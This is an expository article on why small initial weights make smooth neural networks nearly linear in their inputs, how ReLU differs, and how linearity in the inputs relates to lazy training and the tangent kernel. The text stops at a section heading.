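# Near-zero initial weights and the passage from linear to nonlinear in deep network training

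## Weights, activations and the textbook claim

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units and controlled by adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with some choice of weights, usually small random ones, and an algorithm changes them little by little until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. According to a common textbook account, a network whose weights are all close to zero is almost a linear function of its inputs, and it becomes nonlinear only as training enlarges the weights. This account was written for networks with one layer of hidden units and a smooth activation function, and it fits them. Many later networks have more hidden layers, an activation function that isn't smooth, or both.

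### The network as a function

Take an input x made of p numbers, for instance the brightness of p pixels. In a feed-forward network, calculation runs from input to output without loops. With one hidden layer it has two steps. Each hidden unit j first forms a weighted sum of the inputs and adds a constant:

zⱼ = bⱼ + wⱼ₁x₁ + wⱼ₂x₂ + … + wⱼₚxₚ

This sum is the unit's pre-activation. The unit then applies a fixed function σ, the activation function, and the network adds up the results with a second set of weights:

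f(x) = c + a₁σ(z₁) + a₂σ(z₂) + … + aₘσ(zₘ)

The w's and a's are the weights, and the added constants b and c are the biases. "Hidden" means only that the data contain no values for these units.

A function is linear in the inputs if it is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. If σ returned its argument unchanged, f would be linear however many units it had, so all of the network's curvature comes from σ. How nonlinear each unit is depends on the length of its weight vector wⱼ. A short vector keeps the pre-activations in a narrow band, where a smooth σ is almost linear. A long vector spreads them over the whole range of σ, so an S-shaped activation acts almost like a switch.

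A deep network repeats the hidden-layer computation. With h⁰ as the input, layer l computes zˡ = Wˡhˡ⁻¹ + bˡ and then hˡ = σ(zˡ), where Wˡ is the table of weights between layer l − 1 and layer l. The last layer usually omits the activation when the target is a quantity.

Four activation functions matter for what follows.

| Activation | Formula | Value at z = 0 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (sigmoid) | 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | ½ | S-curve, flattening towards 0 and 1 |
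| tanh | (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/(eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) | 0 | S-curve, flattening towards −1 and 1 |
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 | two straight pieces meeting in a corner at zero |
| GELU | z·Φ(z) | 0 | smooth, close to ReLU far from zero |

A unit is saturated when it operates on a flat part of an S-curve, where the slope is nearly zero. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) is a homogeneous activation, meaning that multiplying its input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced the GELU, zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random variable falls below z. The GELU therefore scales its input by a factor that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, whereas ReLU's factor switches abruptly. The GELU is not exactly straight on any interval, but near zero it resembles a line of slope ½, while ReLU has a corner there at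 any magnification.

### Loss, gradient descent and gradient flow

Training needs a measure of misfit. The squared loss adds up the squared errors over the training examples:

L(θ) = Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ; θ))²

Here θ stands for all weights and biases together, and yᵢ is the target for example i. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists the rate at which the loss changes with each entry of θ. Gradient descent moves every entry a little way against its own rate:

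θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ)

The positive number η is the step size, or learning rate. Most practical training estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. For a single example and one hidden layer, the chain rule of calculus gives the two kinds of rate explicitly:

∂L/∂aⱼ = −2(y − f(x))·σ(zⱼ)

∂L/∂wⱼₗ = −2(y − f(x))·aⱼ·σ′(zⱼ)·xₗ

Back-propagation computes such products efficiently through many layers. The second formula contains the outgoing weight aⱼ and the slope σ′(zⱼ) as factors, so a unit's incoming weights hardly change when its outgoing weight is tiny or the unit is saturated.

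Theorists often replace the sequence of steps by a smooth motion called gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become very small:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

Treating training as continuous lets us apply the theory of differential equations, but real training takes finite steps and might follow a different path. Elkabetz and Cohen (2021), in *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, studied this gap by treating gradient descent as Euler's method, the simplest numerical scheme for solving a differential equation. Each step moves the weights at a fixed velocity for a time η, then recomputes the velocity. Their bound on the distance between the continuous and discrete paths depends mainly on how strongly the loss surface curves downward along the path. Where it curves downward, small discrepancies can grow exponentially, and in the worst case the step size has to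 shrink exponentially with the time over which the paths should agree.

Neural networks seem to avoid the worst case, at least in simple settings. Elkabetz and Cohen proved that, for homogeneous activations and near-zero starting weights, the loss has far milder downward curvature along the gradient flow path than at arbitrary points. In their experiments with basic networks, reducing the step size often changed the path of gradient descent only slightly. The theorem does not cover tanh or GELU, which are not homogeneous, and plain gradient flow omits the momentum and random batches used in practice. Gradient flow is a good model of gradient descent on small problems, but it matches industrial training less closely.

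### The claim

The second edition of *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009), a widely used textbook by the statisticians Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman, gives the account in a single paragraph on starting values in its section 11.5. The paragraph makes four claims:

1. Weights near zero give a nearly linear model. The sigmoid then works in its roughly straight middle part, and the network "collapses into an approximately linear model".
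2. Training bends the model gradually. It "starts out nearly linear, and becomes nonlinear as the weights increase", with individual units settling on directions in the input space and adding curvature where the fit requires it.
3. Weights of exactly zero are useless as a start. They give "zero derivatives and perfect symmetry, and the algorithm never moves".
4. Large starting weights are a bad choice too, since they often lead to poor solutions.

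"Linear" here means linear in the inputs. The textbook leaves the first claim as an exercise, for a network with squared loss and no activation on its output, in which only the weights from the inputs to the hidden layer are nearly zero. A worked solution published online, *Ex. 11.2*, points out an unstated assumption that the activation is almost linear near the origin, as the logistic function is.

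Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman apply the second claim to early stopping in the same chapter. If a network starts out nearly linear, stopping its training early leaves it closer to a linear model than training it fully would. They therefore describe early stopping as a way to shrink the fit towards linearity and so limit overfitting, the fitting of noise in the training data.

The chapter offers only indirect evidence for the fourth claim. One simulation trained networks of various sizes, from ten random starts each, on 100 examples generated from a sum of two logistic functions plus noise. A network with two hidden units has the same form as this target, yet two of its ten starts ended no better than ordinary linear regression. The starting weights clearly mattered, but the simulation varied the random draw and kept its scale fixed, so it cannot show that larger starting weights do worse.

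The initialisation scale ε is the typical size of the random starting weights. Whether it counts as "near zero" depends on how many inputs each unit adds up. For inputs standardised to mean zero and standard deviation one, the textbook describes starting weights drawn uniformly between −0.7 and 0.7 as typical. Such weights have a standard deviation of about 0.4, so a sum over p inputs has a typical size of 0.4√p. With two inputs, the pre-activations are around 0.6, where the logistic curve is still close to straight. With 256 standardised inputs, the number of pixels in the chapter's handwriting example, they are around 6.5, where the slope of the curve has fallen from its maximum of 0.25 to about 0.0015. The same weights therefore put the two-input network in the linear region and the 256-input network deep in saturation.

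### Rules for the size of the starting weights

Modern initialisation rules build that number in. Practitioners usually set the biases to zero and draw each weight independently from a distribution with mean zero, so that different units start out different. If a unit adds up n inputs h, and the weights are independent of them, the variance of its pre-activation is

Var(z) = n · Var(w) · E[h²]

where E[h²] is the mean square of the inputs. Every layer multiplies the signal by such a factor. A factor even slightly off 1 compounds with depth, and the signal fades or explodes.

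The simplest remedy bears the name of Yann LeCun, through Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Efficient Backprop*, a collection of practical advice on training. It sets

Var(w) = 1/n_in

where n_in is the number of inputs to the unit. In a network of linear units with zero-mean inputs, this preserves the variance of the signal from layer to layer on the way forward.

Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, added the way back. Gradients travel from the output towards the input, and there the relevant count is n_out, the number of units that a layer feeds. Keeping the forward signal steady requires n_in·Var(w) = 1, while keeping the backward signal steady requires n_out·Var(w) = 1. Both can hold only when the two layers have equal width, so Glorot and Bengio proposed a compromise:

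Var(w) = 2/(n_in + n_out)

Researchers at the time usually drew initial weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n. That gives n·Var(w) = 1/3, so in the linear approximation the variance falls to a third of its previous value at every layer. In Glorot and Bengio's tanh networks, each layer scaled small changes in its input by an average factor of about 0.5 under this method and 0.8 under their new rule. Their derivation of the rule assumes that the network begins in its linear regime, with a symmetric activation of slope 1 at zero. But they also wanted to avoid overly linear units during training, as well as saturated ones, because overly linear units compute nothing interesting.

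The linear assumption fails for ReLU. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, redid the calculation. If the pre-activations are symmetric around zero, ReLU removes half of them, and the mean square of what remains is half the previous variance. Doubling the variance of the weights makes up for the loss:

Var(w) = 2/n_in

This rule keeps the mean square of the signal steady. The course text *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) notes that this is not strictly the variance of the activations, since ReLU outputs have a positive mean.

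The factor of two between the rules matters little in shallow networks but more as depth grows. He and colleagues found that a 22-layer ReLU network converged under both their rule and a forward-only version of the Glorot rule, though the error began to fall sooner under theirs. A 30-layer network converged under their rule but stalled under the Glorot version. By their formula, the Glorot version shrinks the signal's standard deviation by a factor of √2 per layer relative to their rule, or about 33,000 over 30 layers. Where both rules worked, final accuracy was almost the same: the error rates on a 14-layer image classifier were 33.90% and 33.82%. These comparisons support using the He rule to get training started, but they give no reason to expect a better final model.

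The same arithmetic shows how weights can be too small without being zero. Kaiming He and colleagues considered an existing image network with ten convolutional layers, in which each unit takes input from only a small patch of the layer below. If all the weights have a standard deviation of 0.01, the gradient that reaches the second of these layers from the tenth is about 1/17,000 as large as under their rule.

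A test in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) shows something similar for tanh. When random data passed through 20 layers whose weights had a fixed standard deviation of 0.05, the signal's variance collapsed. In the linear approximation, the variance would shrink by a factor of about 10²⁸ at a width of 16 units and about 7,500 at a width of 256. When the weights were instead scaled to the number of inputs, the variance after 20 layers was 0.026, 0.023 and 0.027 at widths of 16, 64 and 256.

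Current practice still builds on the LeCun, Glorot and He rules. *Weight Initialization and Variance Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists extensions for transformers, the architecture of most language models. These extensions combine scaled starting weights with normalisation layers that rescale the signal inside the network. All three rules make individual weights small and pre-activations moderate. A unit with 1,000 inputs gets weights of about 0.03 under the LeCun rule and 0.045 under the He rule, but its pre-activation is of order one if its inputs are. The near-linearity in the textbook's first claim depends on the combined effect of the weights, which is not near zero even though each weight is.

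The first and third claims depend on the activation function. A ReLU network keeps its corners however small its weights are, and the weights of a network with logistic units can change somewhat even from an all-zero start, because each unit outputs ½ when its pre-activation is zero. The second and fourth claims also depend on the network's depth and the data, which together determine what kind of curvature training adds and how large a starting weight must be to do harm.

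## Why small weights make a smooth network nearly linear

For tanh hidden units, a short calculation shows the textbook's first claim, that weights near zero give a nearly linear model. It also gives the size of the error, which depends on the pre-activations. The same calculation applies to deeper networks and other smooth activations, but not to ReLU.

### One hidden layer of tanh units

A Taylor series expresses a smooth function near a point as a sum of powers. Around zero, the series for tanh begins

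tanh(z) = z − z³/3 + 2z⁵/15 − …

Write wⱼ·x for the weighted sum of the inputs to unit j, so that its pre-activation is zⱼ = bⱼ + wⱼ·x. Putting the series into f(x) = c + Σⱼ aⱼ tanh(zⱼ) gives

f(x) = (c + Σⱼ aⱼbⱼ) + (Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ)·x − ⅓ Σⱼ aⱼzⱼ³ + …

The constant and the term in x form a linear function of the inputs, with coefficient Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₗ on input l. To this order, a network with a thousand hidden units therefore behaves like a linear regression with p + 1 coefficients, and the cubic term is the first to add curvature.

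For a single unit, the cubic term is z²/3 times the size of the linear term. Halving the unit's incoming weights and bias halves the linear term but cuts the cubic term to an eighth, so the ratio falls to a quarter of its previous value. Shrinking the weights and biases throughout the network therefore makes it closer to linear.

A tanh unit is close to linear while its pre-activation stays within a few tenths of zero. At a pre-activation of 0.1, tanh equals 0.0997, about 0.3% below the line y = x. At 0.5 it is 7.6% below, and at 1 it is 24% below. The cubic term alone would give 33% at 1, but later terms in the series partly offset it.

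The textbook's exercise makes only the incoming weights small, so the outgoing weights need some limit too. Since tanh(z) differs from z by at most |z|³/3, the network differs from its linear part by at most ⅓ Σⱼ |aⱼ||zⱼ|³. This difference is small if the outgoing weights are moderate, but the linear part can be even smaller. Suppose a network has one input and two hidden units, with z₁ = 2εx, a₁ = 1, z₂ = εx and a₂ = −2. The linear terms cancel, leaving approximately −2ε³x³. The network computes almost a pure cubic, however small ε is, and making the outgoing weights 1/ε³ times as large would give that cubic an ordinary size. Random starting weights are very unlikely to cancel like this, so the example limits the general statement more than the claim about starting values.

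### Other smooth activations

The logistic function is a shifted and rescaled tanh, ½ + ½tanh(z/2), and its series begins

1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) = ½ + z/4 − z³/48 + …

The logistic function's cubic term is z²/12 times its linear term, a quarter of the ratio for tanh. The online solution *Ex. 11.2* approximates the logistic function by ½(1 + z), which has a slope of one half instead of the true one quarter. At z = 1 this approximation gives 1, while the logistic function is about 0.73. The solution still reaches the right conclusion, because a unit with any fixed slope gives a linear model, but that model's coefficients would be too large by a factor of two.

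The GELU behaves differently. Its series begins

zΦ(z) = z/2 + z²/√(2π) − …

For a small pre-activation z, the GELU's first correction to its linear term is quadratic, and its size relative to that term is about 0.8z. Making z ten times smaller therefore makes the GELU's relative deviation from a straight line only ten times smaller, while tanh's becomes a hundred times smaller. At z = 0.1, the GELU deviates by 8% and tanh by 0.3%. The GELU's pre-activation would have to be about 0.004 for its deviation to be that small.

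The table shows how far each function departs from its linear term at two positive pre-activations, as a percentage of that term. It includes the SiLU, z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which closely resembles the GELU.

| Activation | Start of the series | At z = 0.1 | At z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | ½ + z/4 − z³/48 | 0.08% | 7.6% |
| tanh | z − z³/3 | 0.3% | 24% |
| SiLU | z/2 + z²/4 | 5% | 46% |
| GELU | z/2 + 0.40z² | 8% | 68% |

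Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, cover tanh, GELU and SiLU with one formula:

σ(u) = αu + a_q u^q + …

Here α is the slope at zero, which must be positive, and q is the power of the first nonlinear term. The correction relative to the linear term shrinks like u^(q−1), with q = 3 for tanh and q = 2 for the other two. Smoothness is therefore enough for near-linearity, but how small the pre-activations must be depends on q.

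A bias can change q. If a tanh unit has a bias b, its output for a small weighted sum u is

tanh(b + u) ≈ tanh(b) + (1 − tanh²(b))·(u − tanh(b)·u²)

With b = 1 and u = 0.1, the output's change departs from a straight line by about 7%, similar to a GELU. The unit is still nearly linear if u is small enough, even though its pre-activation is around 1. Strictly, near-linearity requires the pre-activation to vary little from one input to another, and the simplest way to ensure this is to keep it near zero. Biases usually start at zero, so tanh units begin with the milder cubic correction and gain a quadratic one as their biases grow.

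### Small weights and small pre-activations

The Taylor argument depends on the size of the pre-activation, which grows with the number of inputs as well as the size of the weights. With 1,000 independent inputs of variance 1, the LeCun rule's weights of about 0.03 give a pre-activation with a standard deviation of 0.03 × √1000, or about 0.95, so the unit often operates where tanh is visibly curved. With ten such inputs and the same weights, the standard deviation is about 0.095, where tanh is within about 0.3% of a straight line. The unit with 1,000 inputs would need weights of about 0.003 to be as close to linear. For language models, *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers* (2026) gives 0.02 as the standard deviation of standard starting weights, which produces a pre-activation of about 0.63 for 1,000 inputs of variance 1.

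The pre-activation z varies with the input, so the departure from linearity at a single value of z doesn't fully show how nonlinear σ is across inputs. Martens, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers*, instead average over a normal distribution of pre-activations. They find the multiple of z that best fits σ(z) in the mean-square sense, then divide the root-mean-square error of that fit by the root-mean-square size of σ(z). The result is 0 for a straight line through the origin. For tanh, it is about 0.26 when the pre-activation has a standard deviation of 1, and about 0.008 when the standard deviation is 0.1.

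Squaring these figures gives shares of the mean-square output. At a standard deviation of 1, a straight line accounts for 93% of a tanh unit's mean-square output and curvature for the other 7%. A single layer under the LeCun rule is therefore more linear than the 24% departure at z = 1 might suggest, but its curvature is not negligible.

The square root in 0.03 × √1000 appears because weights unrelated to the inputs give contributions with random signs, which mostly cancel. When the weights match an input, their contributions add up. Suppose training changes each of the 1,000 weights by 0.001, with the same sign as the corresponding value in one input. If the input values are normally distributed, the pre-activation for that input increases by about 0.8. This may move the unit from the straight part of its curve to the bend, even though each weight has changed by only about 3% of its typical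 size. A network can therefore become nonlinear with hardly any visible increase in the individual weights.

### Deep networks

Depth multiplies the linear parts together. Leaving out biases, Rawal and DeWeese write the linear part of a network with L layers of weights as

f_lin(x) = α^(L−1) · W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x

A product of matrices is a single matrix, so this is again a linear function of the inputs. Each hidden layer adds a correction whose relative size depends on that layer's pre-activations.

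A network has five layers of weights, with tanh after each of the first four. If every layer shrinks its signal tenfold, an input of size 1 produces pre-activations of about 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and an output of about 0.00001. Tanh changes its input by about 0.3% in the first hidden layer, and this change shrinks a hundredfold with each later layer, so the whole network is linear to within about 0.34%.

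However, the output is 100,000 times smaller than the input. If the targets are of ordinary size, the network's predictions are practically zero, and "nearly constant" describes the network as well as "nearly linear" does. The other four layers also shrink the gradient for each layer's weights by a factor of about 10,000, so training begins very slowly.

Not every layer has to shrink the signal. Rawal and DeWeese also analyse networks in which only the first few layers have small weights and the rest have ordinary ones. If the first layer shrinks the signal tenfold and the later ones preserve it, the output of the five-layer network is about 0.1 instead of 0.00001. However, all four hidden layers then have pre-activations of about 0.1, and their corrections add up to about 1.3%. The total grows with depth. Applying tanh to 0.1 a hundred times gives about 0.077, which is 23% below the 0.1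 that a linear network would give, although each step lowers the value by no more than 0.3%. A deep network therefore needs smaller pre-activations than a shallow one to be equally linear.

### Why the argument fails for ReLU

ReLU has a corner at zero, so it has no Taylor series there. It can instead be split exactly into two parts:

max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2

ReLU is the sum of a linear part, z/2, and a V-shaped part, |z|/2, which have the same size at every z. If z becomes a thousand times smaller, so do both parts, and the ratio of their sizes stays at 1. With tanh, the curved part shrinks faster than the linear part.

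The same holds for a whole network. Take a ReLU network without biases that has d layers of weights, and multiply every weight by a positive number c. Since ReLU is homogeneous, each layer passes on one factor of c, and the new output is

c^d · f(x)

In a three-layer bias-free ReLU network, multiplying every weight by c = 0.01 makes the output a million times smaller. The function's corners stay at the same inputs, and the slope changes by the same proportion at each one, so the graph would look identical if the vertical axis were rescaled. The network is therefore no more linear with small weights than with large ones.

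Averaging over inputs gives the same conclusion. For a ReLU unit whose pre-activations are normally distributed with mean zero, the best-fitting straight line with an intercept leaves 27% of the output variance unexplained at any standard deviation. For tanh, the figure is 7% at a standard deviation of 1 and less than 0.01% at 0.1.

Biases complicate the result. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, showed that multiplying all the weights by c has the same effect, up to an overall factor of c^d, as dividing only the biases, by c^k in layer k. Small weights act like large biases. For a single unit max(0, cwx + b), the corner lies at x = −b/(cw), so making the weight ten times smaller moves the corner ten times further from zero. If all the corners move beyond the range of the data, the network is exactly linear on that range. The textbook's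 claim can therefore hold for a ReLU network with fixed, nonzero biases, but biases usually start at zero, which excludes this case.

Hanin and Rolnick also tested the effect of scale by counting the regions of input space on which the pattern of active and inactive units is constant. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 units to memorise 5,000 random points in a plane. The networks started with about 4,600 regions, and the number did not depend strongly on the scale of the initial weights, either before or during training. A count over the whole plane reveals little about how sharply the function bends near the data, so the exact scaling rule is stronger evidence. The scale still affects how a ReLU network trains, but not by making the initial function straighter.

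### Networks that start linear without tiny weights

Weights small enough to make a very deep network nearly linear also shrink its signal almost to zero. Deep linear networks avoid several problems that affect deep nonlinear ones, so some researchers have looked for other ways to make a network linear at the start of training.

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues found that in ReLU networks with starting weights from the He rule, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs halves with every layer. After a few dozen layers, the gradient varies with the input almost like random noise, and averaging it over a batch leaves little common direction to follow. Linear networks do not have this problem, but they cannot learn nonlinear functions.

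Their "looks linear" initialisation makes a ReLU network start out exactly linear. Each layer computes both max(0, h) and max(0, −h) for its input h, and the next layer applies mirrored weights W and −W to the two halves:

W·max(0, h) − W·max(0, −h) = Wh

The corners cancel whatever the size of W. The network stops being linear as soon as training makes the two blocks of weights differ. This normally happens at the first step, because each example produces a gradient for only one half of every pair.

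Balduzzi and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with networks of up to 198 layers. Standard ReLU networks became steadily less accurate with depth, and at 198 layers they did worse than a linear model, which reached 40% accuracy. The "looks linear" networks performed about as well as residual networks, whose shortcut connections add the input of a block of layers to its output. But the "looks linear" networks also started with orthogonal weights (matrices that preserve the length of a vector), while the other networks used the He rule, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of linearity from that of orthogonality.

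A second approach reshapes the activation function. Martens and colleagues replaced σ(z) with

γ(σ(αz + β) + δ)

and chose the four constants before training according to the structure of the network, including its depth. A simple case shows why this helps. The function 10·tanh(0.1z) departs from a straight line by only 0.3% at z = 1, yet its output there is close to 1. The factor 0.1 does what small weights would do, and the factor 10 restores the signal.

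They want near-linear activations because linear activations preserve the angles between inputs. In a deep network with ordinary activations, the angle between the outputs for two inputs tends to become almost independent of the angle between the inputs. The outputs then carry little information about which inputs are similar, and the network trains slowly or generalises poorly.

But a network can also be too linear. Martens and colleagues give the example of a shifted ReLU, max(0, u + a) − a, with a = 10¹⁰⁰. A network built with it can represent everything an ordinary ReLU network can, because its biases could undo the shift. Its corners are so far away, though, that gradient descent would never reach them, and the network would stay linear throughout training. A useful design must start close enough to linear for the signal to survive, while keeping the nonlinearity within reach of training.

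Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022), in *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, describe how the method strikes this balance by fixing ζ, a number that measures how strongly the whole network separates two almost identical inputs. A value of exactly 1 would make the activations linear, so ζ has to be somewhat larger, for example 1.5. In a plain chain of 100 layers, ζ is the product of one factor per layer, so each factor is the hundredth root of 1.5, or about 1.004. By the formulas of Martens and colleagues, the nonlinear part then makes up at most 0.4% of each layer's mean-square output, compared with 7% for an ordinary tanh unit.

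This method did not suit ReLU, whose homogeneity makes one of the constants redundant. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a slope between 0 (ordinary ReLU) and 1 (a straight line). They chose the slope based on the network's depth. For a plain network of 100 layers and one of their usual settings, their formula gives a slope of about 0.57.

The experiments used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent, a plain 101-layer ReLU network reached 41.6% accuracy, the tailored version reached 70.0%, and a residual network of the same depth reached 77.9%. With K-FAC, an optimiser that takes the curvature of the loss into account, the gap narrowed, with the tailored network at 74.2% and the residual network at 77.8%. Straighter activations made the plain networks easier to train, but networks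 with shortcuts were still more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues also propose that shortcuts succeed because they carry a block's input forward unchanged, which makes the network look more linear at the start. They proved that a very wide plain network with their tailored activation transforms the similarities between inputs exactly as a suitably weighted residual network does. In this respect, the common residual architecture already starts out closer to linear.

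In *The Neural Covariance SDE*, Li, Nica and Roy (2022) later worked out how fast the activation must approach a straight line as the network's width and depth grow together. At one rate, the limiting network keeps a usable amount of nonlinearity. Other rates produce either a purely linear network or one whose outputs no longer distinguish between inputs. Their result describes the network before training, so it does not establish which rate is best for learning.

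Recent work has kept the orthogonal starting weights more often than the reshaped activations. Ji, Martens and Lucey (2026), in *Should We Skip Diffusion?*, removed the shortcuts from part of an image-generating transformer and used orthogonal weights similar to those of the 2021 method. They found no need to reshape the activations at the depths they trained, including a version with 12 blocks in that part. *Orthogonal Self-Attention* (2026) takes its starting weights from the same method for a transformer without shortcuts or normalisation layers, and reports encouraging but limited results.

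Near-linear activations are also used after the start of training. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* (2025) adds linear components to activations such as tanh, ReLU and GELU so that a network can keep learning when its task changes. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) notes that careful initialisation has made transformers without shortcuts competitive in some cases, but that very deep ones are still hard to train.

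## Linear in the inputs and linear in the weights

Theorists also call neural networks "almost linear" near their starting weights, but unlike the textbook, they usually mean that the output for a fixed input is almost linear in the weights. The course slides *9. Approximation* use the phrase this way in the heading "Nets near init are almost linear". A network can be almost linear in its weights and strongly curved in its inputs, or the other way round.

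Write θ₀ for the starting weights and θ for the weights later in training. The first-order expansion of the output around the start is

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

where ∇f(x; θ₀) lists the rate at which the output for x changes with each weight. The right-hand side is the linearised network. Doubling the change in the weights doubles the change in its output, so it is linear in the weights. Every smooth network agrees with its linearised version at the very beginning of training. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave the name "lazy training" to the less obvious case in which the two stay close until training stops. In this lazy regime the network's internal features hardly change. In the rich regime the weights change greatly relative to their start, and new features form.

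For a network with one hidden layer and fixed outgoing weights aⱼ, the linearised version is

Σⱼ aⱼ[σ(wⱼ⁰·x) + σ′(wⱼ⁰·x)·(wⱼ − wⱼ⁰)·x]

where wⱼ⁰ is the starting weight vector of unit j. The weights wⱼ enter only through a plain product, but x also appears inside σ and σ′. As Chizat and colleagues point out, the linearised network is therefore generally not linear in x. It amounts to a linear regression on a large set of fixed features, most of them nonlinear functions of the input.

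### The tangent kernel

The tangent kernel measures how strongly a weight update made for one example changes the output on another:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ)·∇f(x′; θ)

This product is large and positive when the same weights raise both outputs. With the squared loss, gradient flow changes the output at x at the rate

df(x)/dt = 2 Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)·(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

Each training example contributes its current error, multiplied by the kernel between that example and x. The equation holds for any differentiable network, but K depends on the weights, so it normally changes during training. If K stays fixed, the equation is linear and training becomes a form of kernel regression, a classical method that predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between examples.

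Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) showed in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that a lazy network's error splits into independent patterns determined by the kernel and the data, and that each pattern shrinks exponentially at its own rate. The network therefore learns some patterns well before others, even though its features never change.

### Why very wide networks can keep the kernel fixed

Take a network with m hidden units, starting weights of order one, and an output divided by √m:

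f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x)

The network's kernel is an average of m terms, one per unit, so for large m it hardly depends on the random draw. The gradient for each weight contains the factor 1/√m, and fitting the data moves each weight by roughly that amount. Each unit then changes the output by about 1/m, and m of these changes in the same direction add up to order one. With 10,000 units, changing every weight by about 1% is enough to fit the data. Each unit's term in the kernel also changes by only about 1%, so the kernel stays almost the same.

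Jacot and colleagues proved the corresponding result for networks of any depth as the width of every hidden layer goes to infinity. The starting kernel approaches a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights, and the kernel stays constant during training. Their proof requires a smooth activation, although they did not think the result required one.

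For finite networks, *9. Approximation* bounds the error of the linearised version when training changes only the hidden units' incoming weights. With m hidden units, a 1/√m output factor, a smooth activation and an input of length at most 1, the error is at most MB²/(2√m), where B is the total distance those weights move from their start and M is the largest size of the activation's second derivative. For ReLU, the bound shrinks only like m^(−1/6), so a million times as many units makes it ten times smaller, compared with a thousand times smaller for a smooth activation. The ReLU bound is weaker because a unit's slope jumps when its pre-activation changes sign, so the proof requires counting the units that might switch. Both bounds are upper limits, and the true error may shrink faster.

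Width is not essential, however. Chizat and colleagues showed that almost any smooth model becomes lazy if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant. A tiny weight change then fits the data, before the gradients have had time to change. For the squared loss, they measure this with the ratio

κ = (starting error) × (size of ∇²f) / (size of ∇f)²

where ∇²f contains the second derivatives with respect to the weights. Training is lazy if κ is far below 1. Multiplying the output by a constant s multiplies ∇²f by s and (∇f)² by s², so κ falls by a factor of s as long as the starting error does not grow. To make the output start at zero, researchers often pair each hidden unit with a copy that has the opposite outgoing weight.

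### Four combinations

A network can show either kind of linearity, both, or neither. The rows of the table describe the function at the start of training, and the columns describe training as a whole.

| | Close to linear in the weights | Far from linear in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear in the inputs** | Ordinary linear regression | Narrow tanh network with very small weights |
| **Nonlinear in the inputs** | Very wide ReLU network in the lazy regime | Narrow ReLU network with very small weights |

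A single tanh unit, f(x) = a·tanh(wx), illustrates the top right cell. Let both weights start at 0.01, and let the target be 0.01x for inputs between −1 and 1. The product aw has to rise from 0.0001 to 0.01, so both weights grow about tenfold, to 0.1. The function stays almost linear in x throughout training, since even at the end tanh(0.1x) is within 0.3% of a straight line. But the kernel, which is close to (a² + w²)xx′, grows a hundredfold. The linearised network would keep its starting kernel and so learn at about a hundredth of the actual network's final rate.

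The wide ReLU network has corners from the start and still fits the data through tiny changes in its weights. The narrow one also has corners, but its weights must grow to many times their initial size before its output reaches an ordinary size. In a smooth network of fixed width, shrinking the initial weights makes the initial function more linear in the inputs but makes training less linear in the weights.

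### An example that can be solved exactly

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied a model that is always linear in its inputs but can be lazy or rich. With one input, it is

f(x) = (u² − v²)x

Start with u = v = α, so that the slope β = u² − v² is zero, and train on the single example x = 1, y = 1. Gradient flow gives

du/dt = 4(1 − β)u

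dv/dt = −4(1 − β)v

The weight u grows at the same relative rate as v shrinks, so their product stays at α². The tangent kernel is 4(u² + v²)xx′, which is 8α²xx′ at the start. Training ends when u² − v² = 1. Since (u² + v²)² = (u² − v²)² + 4(uv)², the final kernel is 4√(1 + 4α⁴)·xx′. Training therefore multiplies the kernel by

√(1 + 1/(4α⁴))

| α | Final u | Final v | Final kernel ÷ starting kernel |
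|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.025 | 9.975 | 1.00001 |
| 1 | 1.272 | 0.786 | 1.12 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.010 | 50 |

At α = 10, each weight moves by 0.25%, but the kernel changes by about 0.001% because the rise in u² almost cancels the fall in v². At α = 0.1, u grows tenfold, v falls to a tenth of its starting value, and the kernel grows fiftyfold. The ratio κ is 1/(4α²) in this model, which gives 0.0025 at α = 10 and 25 at α = 0.1.

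At α = 10, the slope rises fastest at the start and slows in proportion to the remaining error. At α = 0.1, it rises at 0.16 per unit of time at first and about 2 by the halfway point, so its learning curve is S-shaped. The network computes a straight line throughout both runs, so the slow start and later acceleration do not come from curvature in the inputs.

### Which solution each regime finds

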